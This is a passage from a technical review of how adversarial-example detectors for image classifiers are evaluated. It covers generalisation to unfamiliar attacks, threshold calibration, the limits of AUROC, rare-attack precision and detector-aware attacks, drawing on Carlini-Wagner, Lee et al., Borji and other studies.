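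On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each adversarial example with its original and found that the adversarial example had the higher density in 80% of cases. In those cases, a detector that flags inputs below a density threshold must flag the original if it flags the adversarial example. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most 20 percentage points, so a detector with a 5% false positive rate can catch at most 25% of adversarial examples.

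Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, the adversarial examples in Feinman's study mostly had lower densities than the originals, most clearly with a version of BIM that runs for a fixed number of steps. That version keeps going after the label has changed, while the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so the difference in attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Feinman and colleagues also recommended using kernel density together with dropout, but the re-test examined the two separately. Dropout is an exception to the pattern here, catching more of the oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

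Detectors that learn from examples also had trouble with photographs. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones and reported accuracy above 99%. Grosse and colleagues' extra-class detector is similar. When Carlini and Wagner trained both detectors on examples from their own attack, neither did nearly as well on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST (see table).

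One reason may be that the attacks changed CIFAR-10 images much less. The average L2 distance on MNIST was 2.05, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.073, or about 19 of the 255 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.169, equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 values by 0.003, less than one step. The MNIST border may also have helped, because both detectors take raw pixels as input and could have learned to check it. Carlini and Wagner didn't test this, though they could have done so by blanking the border of every attacked digit.

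### Unfamiliar attacks and harder attacks

A detector can miss a new attack because its training data didn't include that kind of change, or because the attack leaves so little trace that training on it wouldn't help much. More varied training data may solve the first problem but not the second.

A detector can miss attacks unlike those it was trained on. Wiyatno and colleagues report that a version of Gong's detector trained on FGSM examples, which change nearly every pixel slightly, could not detect JSMA examples, which have large changes in a few pixels.

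Stronger attacks defeated the detector that Metzen, Genewein and colleagues proposed in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They attached a small network to a hidden layer of a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it on 45,000 images and their adversarial versions, keeping the classifier fixed. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that this detector catches 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of examples from their own attack, with a false positive rate of 28%.

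They say they trained this detector in the same way as Gong's, which suggests that its training data included Carlini-Wagner examples. If so, unfamiliarity with those examples can't explain the drop.

Poor training might explain some of this result. Carlini and Wagner found the detector very difficult to train and tried several optimisers, hyperparameters and starting points. But their version did reach 99% on the simple attacks, so it wasn't simply broken. The result is also consistent with Metzen and colleagues' claim that their detectors generalise to "similar and weaker adversaries", since the Carlini-Wagner attack is stronger. Such a claim is of limited use because an attacker is free to choose a stronger attack.

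Metzen and colleagues also adjusted the detector to the attack. They attached it at one depth for most attacks and at a deeper layer for DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between two labels. This has the same problem as tuning AmI's β to each attack.

Performance fell most sharply for Li and Li's detector. It examines the principal components of each hidden layer and accepts an image only if every stage accepts it. Each stage adds false alarms, so the design depends on very low false positive rates. In the original tests on ImageNet, the first stage caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives, so adding stages seemed likely to cause few false alarms. Carlini and Wagner trained the detector on examples from their attack and measured a first-stage false positive rate of 37% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10. Five stages with a 37% rate would flag 90% of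 clean images if their errors were independent. The complete detector flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

The re-test of Li and Li's detector changed several things at once. Li and Li used ImageNet photographs and an older attack, L-BFGS, while the re-test used smaller images, other classifiers and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The re-test shows that the detector doesn't work in the new setting, but not which change was responsible. Running the new attack on ImageNet, or the old one on CIFAR-10, would have separated the effects of attack and dataset.

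### Perturbation size

Changing only the size of the perturbation can also make a detector fail. Gong and colleagues observed this with their own detector. According to Wiyatno and colleagues' summary, when the detector was trained on FGSM or BIM examples with one ε, it missed examples with a different ε, especially a smaller one.

A weaker version of the same attack can be harder to catch. Suppose a detector is trained on clean images, which score around 0 on whatever it measures, and on images attacked at ε = 8/255, which score around 8. Training will put the boundary somewhere near 4, so images attacked at 2/255 might score around 2 and pass as clean.

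Smaller perturbations fool the classifier less often, so a low detection rate at a tiny ε may do little harm. To check, evaluators can measure the joint success rate, which is the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and evade the detector. Very small perturbations can still fool an undefended classifier. The Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 changed each value by less than one brightness step (1/255) on average. A designer who trains and tests a detector only at 8/255 learns little about how it handles perturbations that small.

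*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) has a better design. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it tests a detector trained at one ε on the same attack at other values of ε. It also tests detectors trained on one attack against different attacks.

### Training on one attack and testing on four others

More recent papers often build such changes into their main tests. One 2026 paper, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, concerns models like CLIP, which measure how well an image matches a piece of text. Its detector compares an image with 70 general prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. It then computes 43 numbers that summarise the matches and how much they shift when the image is slightly blurred or moved. A small neural network turns these numbers into a score.

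The researchers trained the detector on PGD examples and tested it, without retraining, on four other attacks: MI-FGSM, the flow attack, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. MI-FGSM is BIM with momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps. The flow attack bends the image instead of adding noise to it. For comparison, the researchers also trained a separate detector on each attack. The averages below cover all nine combinations of three CLIP-style models and three datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, which has fewer but larger photographs than CIFAR-10.

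| Attack | AUROC, trained on the same attack | AUROC, trained on PGD | Lowest AUROC, trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.922 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.924 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.904 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.901 |

These losses are much smaller than those of 2017. The flow attack causes the largest loss, which makes sense because it has the least in common with PGD. The good results on MI-FGSM and AutoAttack are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because MI-FGSM closely resembles PGD and AutoAttack includes two variants of it. On Tiny-ImageNet, the researchers replaced the standard AutoAttack with a 20-step fallback, which is probably even more like PGD.

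Perturbation size also barely varies across the tests. PGD, MI-FGSM and AutoAttack all use the same L∞ budget on a given dataset, either 0.04 or 0.03, so the tests don't check for the weakness that Gong and colleagues found. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no budget, but here it runs with c fixed at 5 and a margin κ of 10. Without a search over c, it may have made larger changes than necessary, which may be easier to detect.

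The paper gives only the AUROC for unfamiliar attacks, but another of its experiments allows a rough conversion to detection rates. On CIFAR-10 with PGD, a cut-down version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 74% of adversarial examples at a 5% false positive rate. The full version had an AUROC of 0.987 and caught 93% at the same rate. If the ROC curves have similar shapes, the average AUROC of 0.945 on Carlini-Wagner examples would mean that the detector misses about a quarter of them at a 5% false positive rate.

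A simple baseline in the same paper uses only the model's confidence in its top label and needs no training on attacks. Its performance can depend heavily on the dataset. With ViT-B/32, one of the three models, its AUROC on Carlini-Wagner examples is 0.583 on STL-10, not far above guessing, and 0.995 on Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, the baseline beats the PGD-trained detector in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and unfamiliar attack.

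Confidence alone separates clean from attacked images so well on that dataset that a high score there is weak evidence that a more elaborate detector has found anything beyond what confidence captures. The score could be an artefact of how these attacks stop, much like the MNIST border. The STL-10 results are more informative, since confidence does badly there and the PGD-trained detector's AUROC never falls below 0.901. These figures are all for oblivious attacks. Against detector-aware versions of PGD, Carlini-Wagner and flow, the detector's mean AUROC is 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10.

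### Changing the classifier

Many detectors use the hidden-layer outputs of the classifier they protect. If the owner replaces the classifier, those outputs have a different meaning. *GraphRectify* tests the effect of this change and proposes a way to adapt the old detector.

The detector takes features from four depths of the classifier and converts each into a list of 128 numbers. A graph network, which learns from the relationships between these lists, then produces a score. To adapt the detector to a new classifier, the researchers keep the graph network fixed and train only the conversion and a small correction:

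corrected list = new list + 0.1 · tanh(R(new list, old list))

The old list is the old classifier's output for the same image, and R is a small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can change each number by at most 0.1. A user has to keep running both classifiers.

The researchers tested three changes of classifier: ResNet18 to ResNet34, the reverse, and ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, which has a different design. They produced 2,700 results by combining these changes with three datasets (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers), five amounts of training data, four detector-aware attacks, five versions of the detector and three random seeds.

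| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Old detector, no adaptation | 0.299 |
| New detector trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| GraphRectify | 0.877 |
| GraphRectify without the correction | 0.819 |
| GraphRectify without the old classifier's features | 0.819 |

An AUROC of 0.299 is far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the two classifiers' features, but a mismatch alone would more likely give a value near 0.5. The attacks probably account for the rest of the drop, because they deliberately lower the detector's score, and an attacker who can lower it easily will make adversarial examples look less suspicious than clean images. An oblivious test, in which the attacks ignore the detector, would have shown how much damage the change of classifier does by itself. The old detector's AUROC on its original classifier under the same attacks would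 also have shown this, but the results leave it out.

The AUROC for MobileNetV2 is even lower, at 0.141, but the unadapted detector in that test is hardly the same as the old one. MobileNetV2's features differ in dimensions from ResNet18's, so the researchers used random conversion layers where the old ones didn't fit.

GraphRectify's advantage over a new detector depends heavily on the dataset. Averaged over the five amounts of training data, the AUROCs are:

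| Dataset | New detector | GraphRectify | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.819 | 0.938 | +0.119 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.897 | 0.915 | +0.018 |
| STL-10 | 0.803 | 0.776 | −0.027 |

Most of the average gain of 0.037 comes from SVHN. Tests on STL-10 alone would have favored training a new detector, as would tests with only 1% of the training data, where the new detector leads by 0.789 to 0.764. With FGSM as the only attack, the two methods would have tied at 0.836.

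The new detector may also have had too little training. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, it was trained from scratch with at most 100 updates (five passes of up to 20 batches each). GraphRectify got the same number of updates but started with a trained graph network. On CIFAR-10, the new detector did slightly worse with all the data (0.888) than with a tenth of it (0.916), which suggests that the short training kept it from benefiting from more images.

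The ranking of the attacks is also strange, because more steps should help an attacker. GraphRectify's AUROC was lowest against FGSM, which takes a single step, and highest, at 0.912, against a 100-step attack. Perhaps the longer attacks are optimized mainly to fool the classifier, or perhaps the AUROC includes FGSM images that failed to fool it and look nearly clean. Separate results for successful attacks would help to decide between these explanations.

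### Choosing tests that reveal artefacts

Datasets should differ in how they were made as well as in what they show. MNIST and another set of centred digits on a black background could share an artefact. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no blank border, and Tiny-ImageNet has many more classes, which affects how confident a classifier is.

Testers can easily include altered clean images. They can add random noise of the same size as the attack, or put faint noise in the border of clean digits, and count how many images the detector flags. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector would very likely have flagged the digits with noisy borders, although nobody had attacked them. Changes to the data can also affect another defence, training classifiers on adversarial examples. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) found that altering the input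 data without changing its meaning can make these classifiers significantly more or less robust.

It also helps to run a trivial detector on the same data, such as one that checks only confidence or only pixels that are normally zero. If the trivial detector does nearly as well as the proposed one, the tester needs harder data or a harder attack.

The attacks should work in different ways. A reasonable set would include one that spreads small changes over the whole image, one that changes a few pixels, one that bends the image and one that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The tester can score the detector on each attack before and after training it on that attack. If the detector does badly at first but well after training, the attack was just unfamiliar. If it still does badly, as Metzen's detector seems to have done on Carlini-Wagner examples, the attack is hard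 to detect.

Tests should cover perturbation sizes down to the point where the attack rarely fools the classifier. Training the detector at each size and testing it at all the others takes more work than using a single size, but it shows whether the detector has overfit to one size. Each result should include the joint success rate as well as the detection rate.

When an evaluation uses a new classifier, three scores are useful: the old detector on the old classifier, the old detector on the new classifier, and a fully trained new detector on the new classifier. Measuring these first with oblivious attacks separates the effect of the new classifier from the effect of an attacker who targets the detector.

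Testers should test each change separately before combining it with others, so that they can identify the cause of a failure. They should also test the combinations, and report individual results alongside any average, because a method can do well on average and still do worse than its competitors on one dataset. Many laboratories can run tests on this scale. The main experiments on the vision-language detector, with three datasets, three models and five attacks, took about 70 hours on a few GPUs.

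## Setting thresholds and hyperparameters

Testers can inflate a detector's results by tuning and testing it on the same data, even when the datasets and attacks are varied. The separate values of β for AmI were one example. Setting the threshold on the wrong images can distort the results just as much.

### Four sets of data

A careful evaluation uses a different set of images for each of four steps:

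1. Fit the detector, for instance by computing the average activations for each class.
2. Choose the hyperparameters, such as which layers of the classifier to use.
3. Set the threshold on clean images. For a 5% false positive rate, this is the score that 5% of them exceed.
4. Test the detector on new clean images and on attacked images.

The tester should set the threshold before scoring any attacked test images and use the same one for every attack. A photograph and its attacked versions should stay in the same data split, because otherwise the detector may be tested on versions of a photograph that was used to train or tune it.

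Merging steps 2 and 3 makes the false positive rate look too low. Suppose a tester tries 50 hyperparameter settings, sets the threshold for each to flag 5% of the same clean images, and keeps the setting with the highest detection rate. A setting whose threshold came out too low by chance is more likely to be kept, because a low threshold catches more attacks, but it will also flag more than 5% of new clean images. The effect is small with thousands of images but can be large with a hundred.

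In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least some data snooping in 73% of them. Data snooping is the use of information that wouldn't be available in practice. They note that it can be hard to avoid in general, but that strictly separating the data is enough to prevent it when choosing hyperparameters and thresholds.

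### Tuning on the attack used in the test

Using separate images for each set helps little if every set contains the same attack. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) measured the effect of sharing an attack across sets. It introduced a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from a group of points relative to how much the group varies in each direction.

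Let h(x) be the activations of a hidden layer for input x, and let μ_c be their average over the training images of class c. The squared distance from x to class c is

d²(x, c) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

and the detector's score is the smallest of these distances over all classes. S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. If one activation has a standard deviation of 1 and another has a standard deviation of 10, and they are uncorrelated, then a deviation of 3 in both gives d² = (3/1)² + (3/10)² = 9.09. Nearly all of this comes from the first activation, where a deviation of 3 is unusual.

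Lee and colleagues use a tied covariance, which is one matrix for all classes:

S = (1/N) · Σ (h(xᵢ) − μ_c)(h(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all N training images and c is the class of image i. The per-class version computes a separate matrix S_c from the images of each class. This allows trucks to vary in different ways from cats, but leaves far fewer images for each matrix.

The full detector combines distances from several layers and slightly alters each image before scoring it. The layer weights and the size of the alteration need tuning. Lee and colleagues tuned this detector and two others on a tenth of the test images and evaluated them on the rest. They did this once with the same attack in both parts, and once with FGSM for tuning and other attacks for testing. These are the AUROCs for one CIFAR-10 classifier:

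| Detector | BIM, tuned on BIM | BIM, tuned on FGSM | DeepFool, tuned on DeepFool | DeepFool, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | 0.968 | 0.031 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Distances to nearest neighbours | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.851 | 0.709 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.834 | 0.834 |

An AUROC of 0.031 means that the first detector ranks almost every BIM example as less suspicious than a clean image. Reversing its score would give 0.969, almost exactly what tuning on BIM achieved, so most of the benefit of tuning may have come from learning which end of the score indicates an attack. The score is probably reversed because FGSM often leaves the classifier with low confidence, while BIM keeps changing the image until the classifier has high confidence in the wrong label. A detector that has learned from FGSM to treat low confidence as suspicious would therefore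 rate BIM examples as clean.

The Mahalanobis detector does much better here, but the choice of tuning attack still affects it. On a different CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUROC on DeepFool fell from 0.916 to 0.781 when the tuning used FGSM.

The same problem occurs in out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a house number sent to an animal classifier. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found that the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC varied significantly with the outlier dataset used to choose its hyperparameters. To account for this, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tune on one kind of outlier and test on another, for every combination. In more than 10,000 experiments, they found that the usual tests, which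 tune and test on the same kind, could be misleadingly optimistic. The same procedure works for adversarial examples, with attacks in place of outlier datasets.

### A threshold set on the fitting data

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) gives an unusually clear example of a bad threshold because he found the error in his own results and reported both versions.

His examples differ from the usual kind because he makes a large, visible change to the image while keeping the classifier's label correct. His attack repeatedly adjusts the image to lower the loss for the true label, and pushes the image back out whenever it comes within a chosen L2 distance of the original. On CIFAR-10, he tested detectors at a distance of about 12, roughly 70 times the average change the Carlini-Wagner attack needed in the 2017 re-test. In a pilot with five people, participants recognised only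 9% of images changed by about this much, compared with 85% of clean ones. The classifier still gave the correct label with almost complete confidence.

Borji first tested a tied Mahalanobis detector on adversarial examples made without regard to it, and it flagged all of them. He then made detector-aware examples by adding the tied distance to the attack's objective. These evaded the tied detector. A per-class detector appeared robust because it still flagged all of them, however much weight the attack gave to the distance.

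Borji set the detector's threshold on the same images he used to fit the detector. On held-out clean images, its false positive rate was 77%.

He then set every threshold on held-out clean images, aiming for 5%:

| Inputs | Tied | Per-class | Tied, earlier layer | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Made without regard to detectors | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
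| Made to evade the tied detector | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Made to evade both tied detectors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the corrected threshold, the per-class detector catches 95% of the first group of examples. It catches none of the detector-aware ones, even though the attack's objective included only tied distances and so did not target this detector. Every example in the table kept its correct label.

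These detection rates don't carry over to ordinary adversarial examples, because nothing in this test made the classifier wrong. They also depend on the classifier. When Borji replaced the network with a small vision transformer, the tied detector caught at most 50% of the examples, even when they were made without regard to the detector. But the 77% figure comes from clean images alone, so the calibration error would have been just as serious in a test of any other attack.

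### Why fitting images score too low

The detector computes its averages and covariances from the fitting images, so it adapts to their quirks as well as to what is typical of the class. New images have different quirks and lie farther from the averages, so more than 5% of them will exceed a threshold that only 5% of the fitting images exceed.

The size of the error depends on how many images there are for each covariance matrix. Suppose the hidden layer has 512 activations, and they follow a normal distribution. If the covariance formula divides by the number of images, as above, the average squared distance of the fitting images is always exactly 512, no matter how many there are. For new images and a covariance matrix fitted to n images of one class, the expected squared distance is

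512 · (n + 1) / (n − 514).

With 5,000 images this is about 571, and it approaches 512 as n grows. The table compares a tied matrix computed from 50,000 images with per-class matrices computed from 5,000 each. Its values are approximate and cover only an image's distance to its own class.

| Version | Images per matrix | Average d², fitting images | Average d², new images | True false positive rate at a "5%" threshold |
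|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 50,000 | 512 | 518 | 7% |
| Per-class | 5,000 | 512 | 571 | 57% |

The distances of individual images vary by only about 6%, so an increase from 512 to 571 moves the whole distribution past the threshold. With 4,000 images per class, the false positive rate would be about 75%. These figures are illustrative, not a reconstruction of Borji's experiment, but they show that ordinary overfitting can produce an error as large as his. Real detectors can have a further problem if the fitting images were also used to train the classifier, because a network's activations are often more regular on images it was trained on.

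### How a high AUROC can hide a failure

The per-class detector's two results also suggest that AUROC might have been misleading here. If both runs used the same detector-aware examples, they all scored between the two thresholds. Of the clean images, 77% scored above the first threshold and 4% above the second, so the AUROC could then be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.96. Even at 0.96, the detector would catch none of these examples at the second threshold.

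A small example shows how this can happen. A tester scores 100 clean and 100 adversarial images:

| Score | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 0 |

Suppose a detector gives every adversarial image a score of 2, while 90 of 100 clean images score lower and the other 10 score higher. The AUROC is 0.90, but to catch any adversarial images, the tester has to flag scores of 2 and above, which gives a false positive rate of 10%. If the limit is 5%, the detector catches no adversarial images. The same can happen with real data if a few clean images are blurred, oddly cropped or otherwise unusual, and score higher than any adversarial image.

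It is possible to work out the lowest detection rate that a given AUROC allows. Let A be the AUROC, and let t be the detection rate at a false positive rate α. The ROC curve can't be higher than t to the left of α, or higher than 1 to the right of it, so A ≤ α·t + (1 − α). Rearranging gives

t ≥ (A − (1 − α)) / α.

| AUROC | Guaranteed detection at 5% false positives | Guaranteed detection at 1% false positives |
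|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

Most detectors do better than these minimums, but a reader who sees only an AUROC has no way of knowing by how much.

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, which scores an image by an adjusted version of the classifier's confidence, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the outliers. The AUROC was 0.899, but at a 5% false positive rate the detector missed 51% of the house numbers. A threshold chosen using the house numbers made the false positive rate and the miss rate both 18.5%, which looks much better but depends on knowing in advance what the outliers will be. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using one threshold for all test datasets and choosing it without looking at any of them.

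*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for language models, where detectors of unsafe content with AUROCs around 0.9 often have much lower detection rates at a 5% false positive rate.

Papers also sometimes confuse detection rate with AUROC. Lee and colleagues write in their introduction that their detector catches 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples while accepting 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Their results table gives 95.84% as the AUROC for the same attack and dataset. In their other experiments, detection rates near 96% usually go with AUROCs of about 99%, so the figure in the introduction is probably a mislabelled AUROC. Readers need to check which inputs a paper calls positive. Lee and colleagues call clean images positive, so their "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate" is the detection rate at a 5% false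 positive rate.

Arp and colleagues suggest bringing AUROC closer to real use by computing the area only up to the highest practical false positive rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual situations in reinforcement learning, uses AUROC as its main measure of how well scores separate these situations from normal ones, but also reports errors at the operating threshold.

### When attacks are rare

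Most tests use about as many attacked images as clean ones. In such a test, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate looks good because 95% of its alarms are real, but a deployed detector might receive one attack in 10,000 inputs.

Suppose a service receives one million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial. The detector catches 95 of the 100, but it also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean inputs. That produces 49,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 527 is real.

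| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The table generously assumes that the detection rate stays at 95%. In practice, a stricter threshold would usually catch fewer attacks as well.

If a share p of inputs are adversarial, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, then

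share of alarms that are real = p·D / (p·D + (1 − p)·F).

This quantity is called precision. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting it for rare events, but it is only meaningful if p is realistic. The same detector has a precision of 95% in a balanced test and 0.19% here. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary, also depends on p.

When nearly all inputs are clean, the share of inputs that the detector flags is almost the same as its false positive rate (5.009% against 5% in the example), so an operator can monitor that rate without knowing which inputs are attacks. If a detector set for a 5% false positive rate starts flagging 15% of inputs, the clean inputs have probably changed, although a surge in attacks could have the same effect.

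### How precise the measured rates are

A detection rate measured on a small test set may differ noticeably from the true rate. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for a detector that catches 95% of the adversarial examples in a test.

| Adversarial examples | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| 200 | 190 | 91.0% to 97.6% |
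| 1,000 | 950 | 93.5% to 96.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 94.6% to 95.4% |

AmI's lowest published detection rate, 85 out of 100, has a confidence interval of 76% to 91%. A difference of a few percentage points between two detectors means little in a test of that size. A detector that catches none of 200 examples could still have a true detection rate as high as 1.8%.

These intervals assume that the examples are independent. Five attacks on the same 200 photographs produce 1,000 adversarial examples, but a photograph that is easy to attack in one way may be easy to attack in others. To allow for this, a tester can resample whole photographs, keeping all the attacked versions of each one together, and measure how much the detection rate varies. The intervals also apply only to the attacks tested.

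The threshold is uncertain too, because it is estimated from a limited number of calibration images. If a tester uses 199 clean images and flags anything that scores above the tenth highest, the false positive rate will be 5% on average, but the true rate for any one set of calibration images could easily be anywhere from 2.4% to 8.4%. With 1,999 images and the hundredth-highest score, the range narrows to between 4.1% and 6.0%. Measuring the false positive rate again on the test images shows how close it is to the 5% target.

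### Choosing a false positive rate

The right false positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm and how many inputs the service receives. If a team can review 200 alarms a day and the service receives a million inputs a day, the false positive rate can be at most 200 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.02%. The rates below are rough suggestions. The last column gives the number of clean test images needed to support each rate with 95% confidence if the detector flags none of them. It uses the rule that zero false alarms in n images puts the upper limit on the false positive rate at about 3/n.

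| Use | False positive rate | Clean images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing detectors in research | 5% and 1% | 60 and 300 |
| Asking a user to retake a photograph | 1% | 300 |
| Sending inputs from a busy service to human reviewers | 0.1% or lower | 3,000 |
| Blocking inputs automatically, with no review | 0.01% or lower | 30,000 |

These sample sizes are minimums. A detector whose actual false positive rate is just under the limit will usually flag a few clean images, and the tester will then need several times as many test images to show that it meets the limit. The standard CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of 0.03%, three times the limit suggested for automatic blocking.

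## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A well-chosen threshold sets how many clean images a detector flags, but the detection rate at that threshold depends on the attack. Most tests so far used attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows the detector can search for adversarial images that it doesn't flag, so a tester has to find out whether such images exist.

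### The attacker's problem

Let f be the classifier, g the detector's score and τ its threshold, so that the detector flags an image x′ when g(x′) > τ. Starting from an image x with true label y, the attacker needs an x′ that meets three conditions:

- f(x′) ≠ y, or f(x′) = t in a targeted attack;
- g(x′) ≤ τ;
- the distance between x and x′ is at most ε.

An oblivious attack ignores the second condition, so a detector may flag every image it produces while other images nearby meet all three.

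Oblivious and detector-aware tests can give very different results, as blurring shows. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours stopped 80% of the oblivious MNIST examples that Carlini and Wagner tried. But this blurring is equivalent to adding a layer at the front of the network, and when they attacked the network with that layer included, the average distance to an adversarial example didn't increase.

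An x′ that meets all three conditions proves that the detector fails on that image. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the detector works, because the attack may be flawed.

### One function for the classifier and the detector

Most attacks need a single quantity to minimise, while the attacker has two networks to fool. Carlini and Wagner solved this for Gong's detector, a separate network, by treating "adversarial" as an extra label. If the classifier has N labels with raw scores Z₁ to Z_N, and the detector has a raw score D that is positive when it flags the image, the combined function is

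- G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each of the N ordinary labels;
- G(x)_(N+1) = (D(x) + 1) · (the largest Z(x)ᵢ) for the extra label.

Suppose there are three labels with scores of 4, 10 and 7. If D = 0.5, the extra label has the highest score, 1.5 × 10 = 15. If D = −0.5, the extra label scores only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so G chooses the second label, as the classifier would without a detector. An image that G assigns to the target label therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector. This works as long as the largest ordinary score is positive.

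The Carlini-Wagner attack can then run on G unchanged. It reduces the gap between the target's score and the highest other score. If the target is the third label and D = 0.5, the extra label is 8 points ahead of the target and the second label is 3 points ahead, so the attack first lowers D. Once D is low enough that the second label scores higher than the extra label, the attack reduces the second label's lead instead.

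Carlini and Wagner made G mostly linear because no single value of the attack's constant c would work throughout the search if the loss varied by several orders of magnitude.

Kernel density needed a different approach, because the detector computes a density instead of a network output. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack's objective:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(−log KDE(x′) − m, 0)),

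where ℓ is the usual loss for the target label and m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. They first ran the ordinary attack, then used its result as the starting point for this one, which let them choose a different c for each stage.

### The 2017 results

As before, a larger average L2 distance means that the detector adds more protection.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
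|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Second network (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Network on a hidden layer (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

The first two detectors, which did so well against oblivious attacks on MNIST, added almost nothing against an attacker who knew about them, and on CIFAR-10 they increased the distance by less than 5%. The 34% increase for Metzen's detector is larger, but it starts from a tiny distance. An L2 distance of 0.227, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about one brightness step out of 255.

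Kernel density did best in this group. Evading it took a distortion of 3.81, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 35 brightness steps, and Carlini and Wagner say people can begin to notice changes this large. However, the attack's penalty disappears only when the image's density exceeds the median for training images, so a detector would have to flag roughly half of all clean images to catch the result. An attacker facing a threshold with a 5% false positive rate could probably succeed with a smaller change.

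Secrecy about the training data didn't help much either. An attacker with only 5% of the data could build a private density estimate and evade the real detector at the same distance. Examples built against one copy of Metzen's detector evaded another copy, trained on different data, 84% of the time. This rose to 98% when the attacker accepted a 28% larger distance. (Carlini and Wagner give the dataset for this transfer test as MNIST, although their other tests of Metzen's detector use CIFAR-10.)

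The defence that keeps only an image's main components shows why the baseline matters. Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to a simple fully connected network, which was nearly three times as hard to attack with the first 25 components as with all 784. But almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard design for images, was even harder to attack with no defence. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same reduction to a convolutional network, it gave no benefit.

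That attack changes only the first components, so it also defeats Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which looks for unusual values in the last ones.

### Why adding two losses can stall

A more common way to attack a detector is to add its score to the classifier's loss:

minimise L(x′) + λ · g(x′), with x′ within the budget.

L is low when the classifier gives the target label, and λ sets how much weight the detector gets. Bryniarski and colleagues explain that weighting the detector this way often works badly because the right λ isn't known in advance and the best value can change during the search.

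Suppose a two-pixel image has gradients ∇L = (3, 1) and ∇g = (−2, 1). Their dot product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so a small step along −∇L lowers L but raises g, and vice versa. The table shows the approximate effect of moving the image by −0.1 times each vector.

| Vector | Change in L | Change in g |
|---|---|---|
| ∇L alone: (3, 1) | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| ∇g alone: (−2, 1) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
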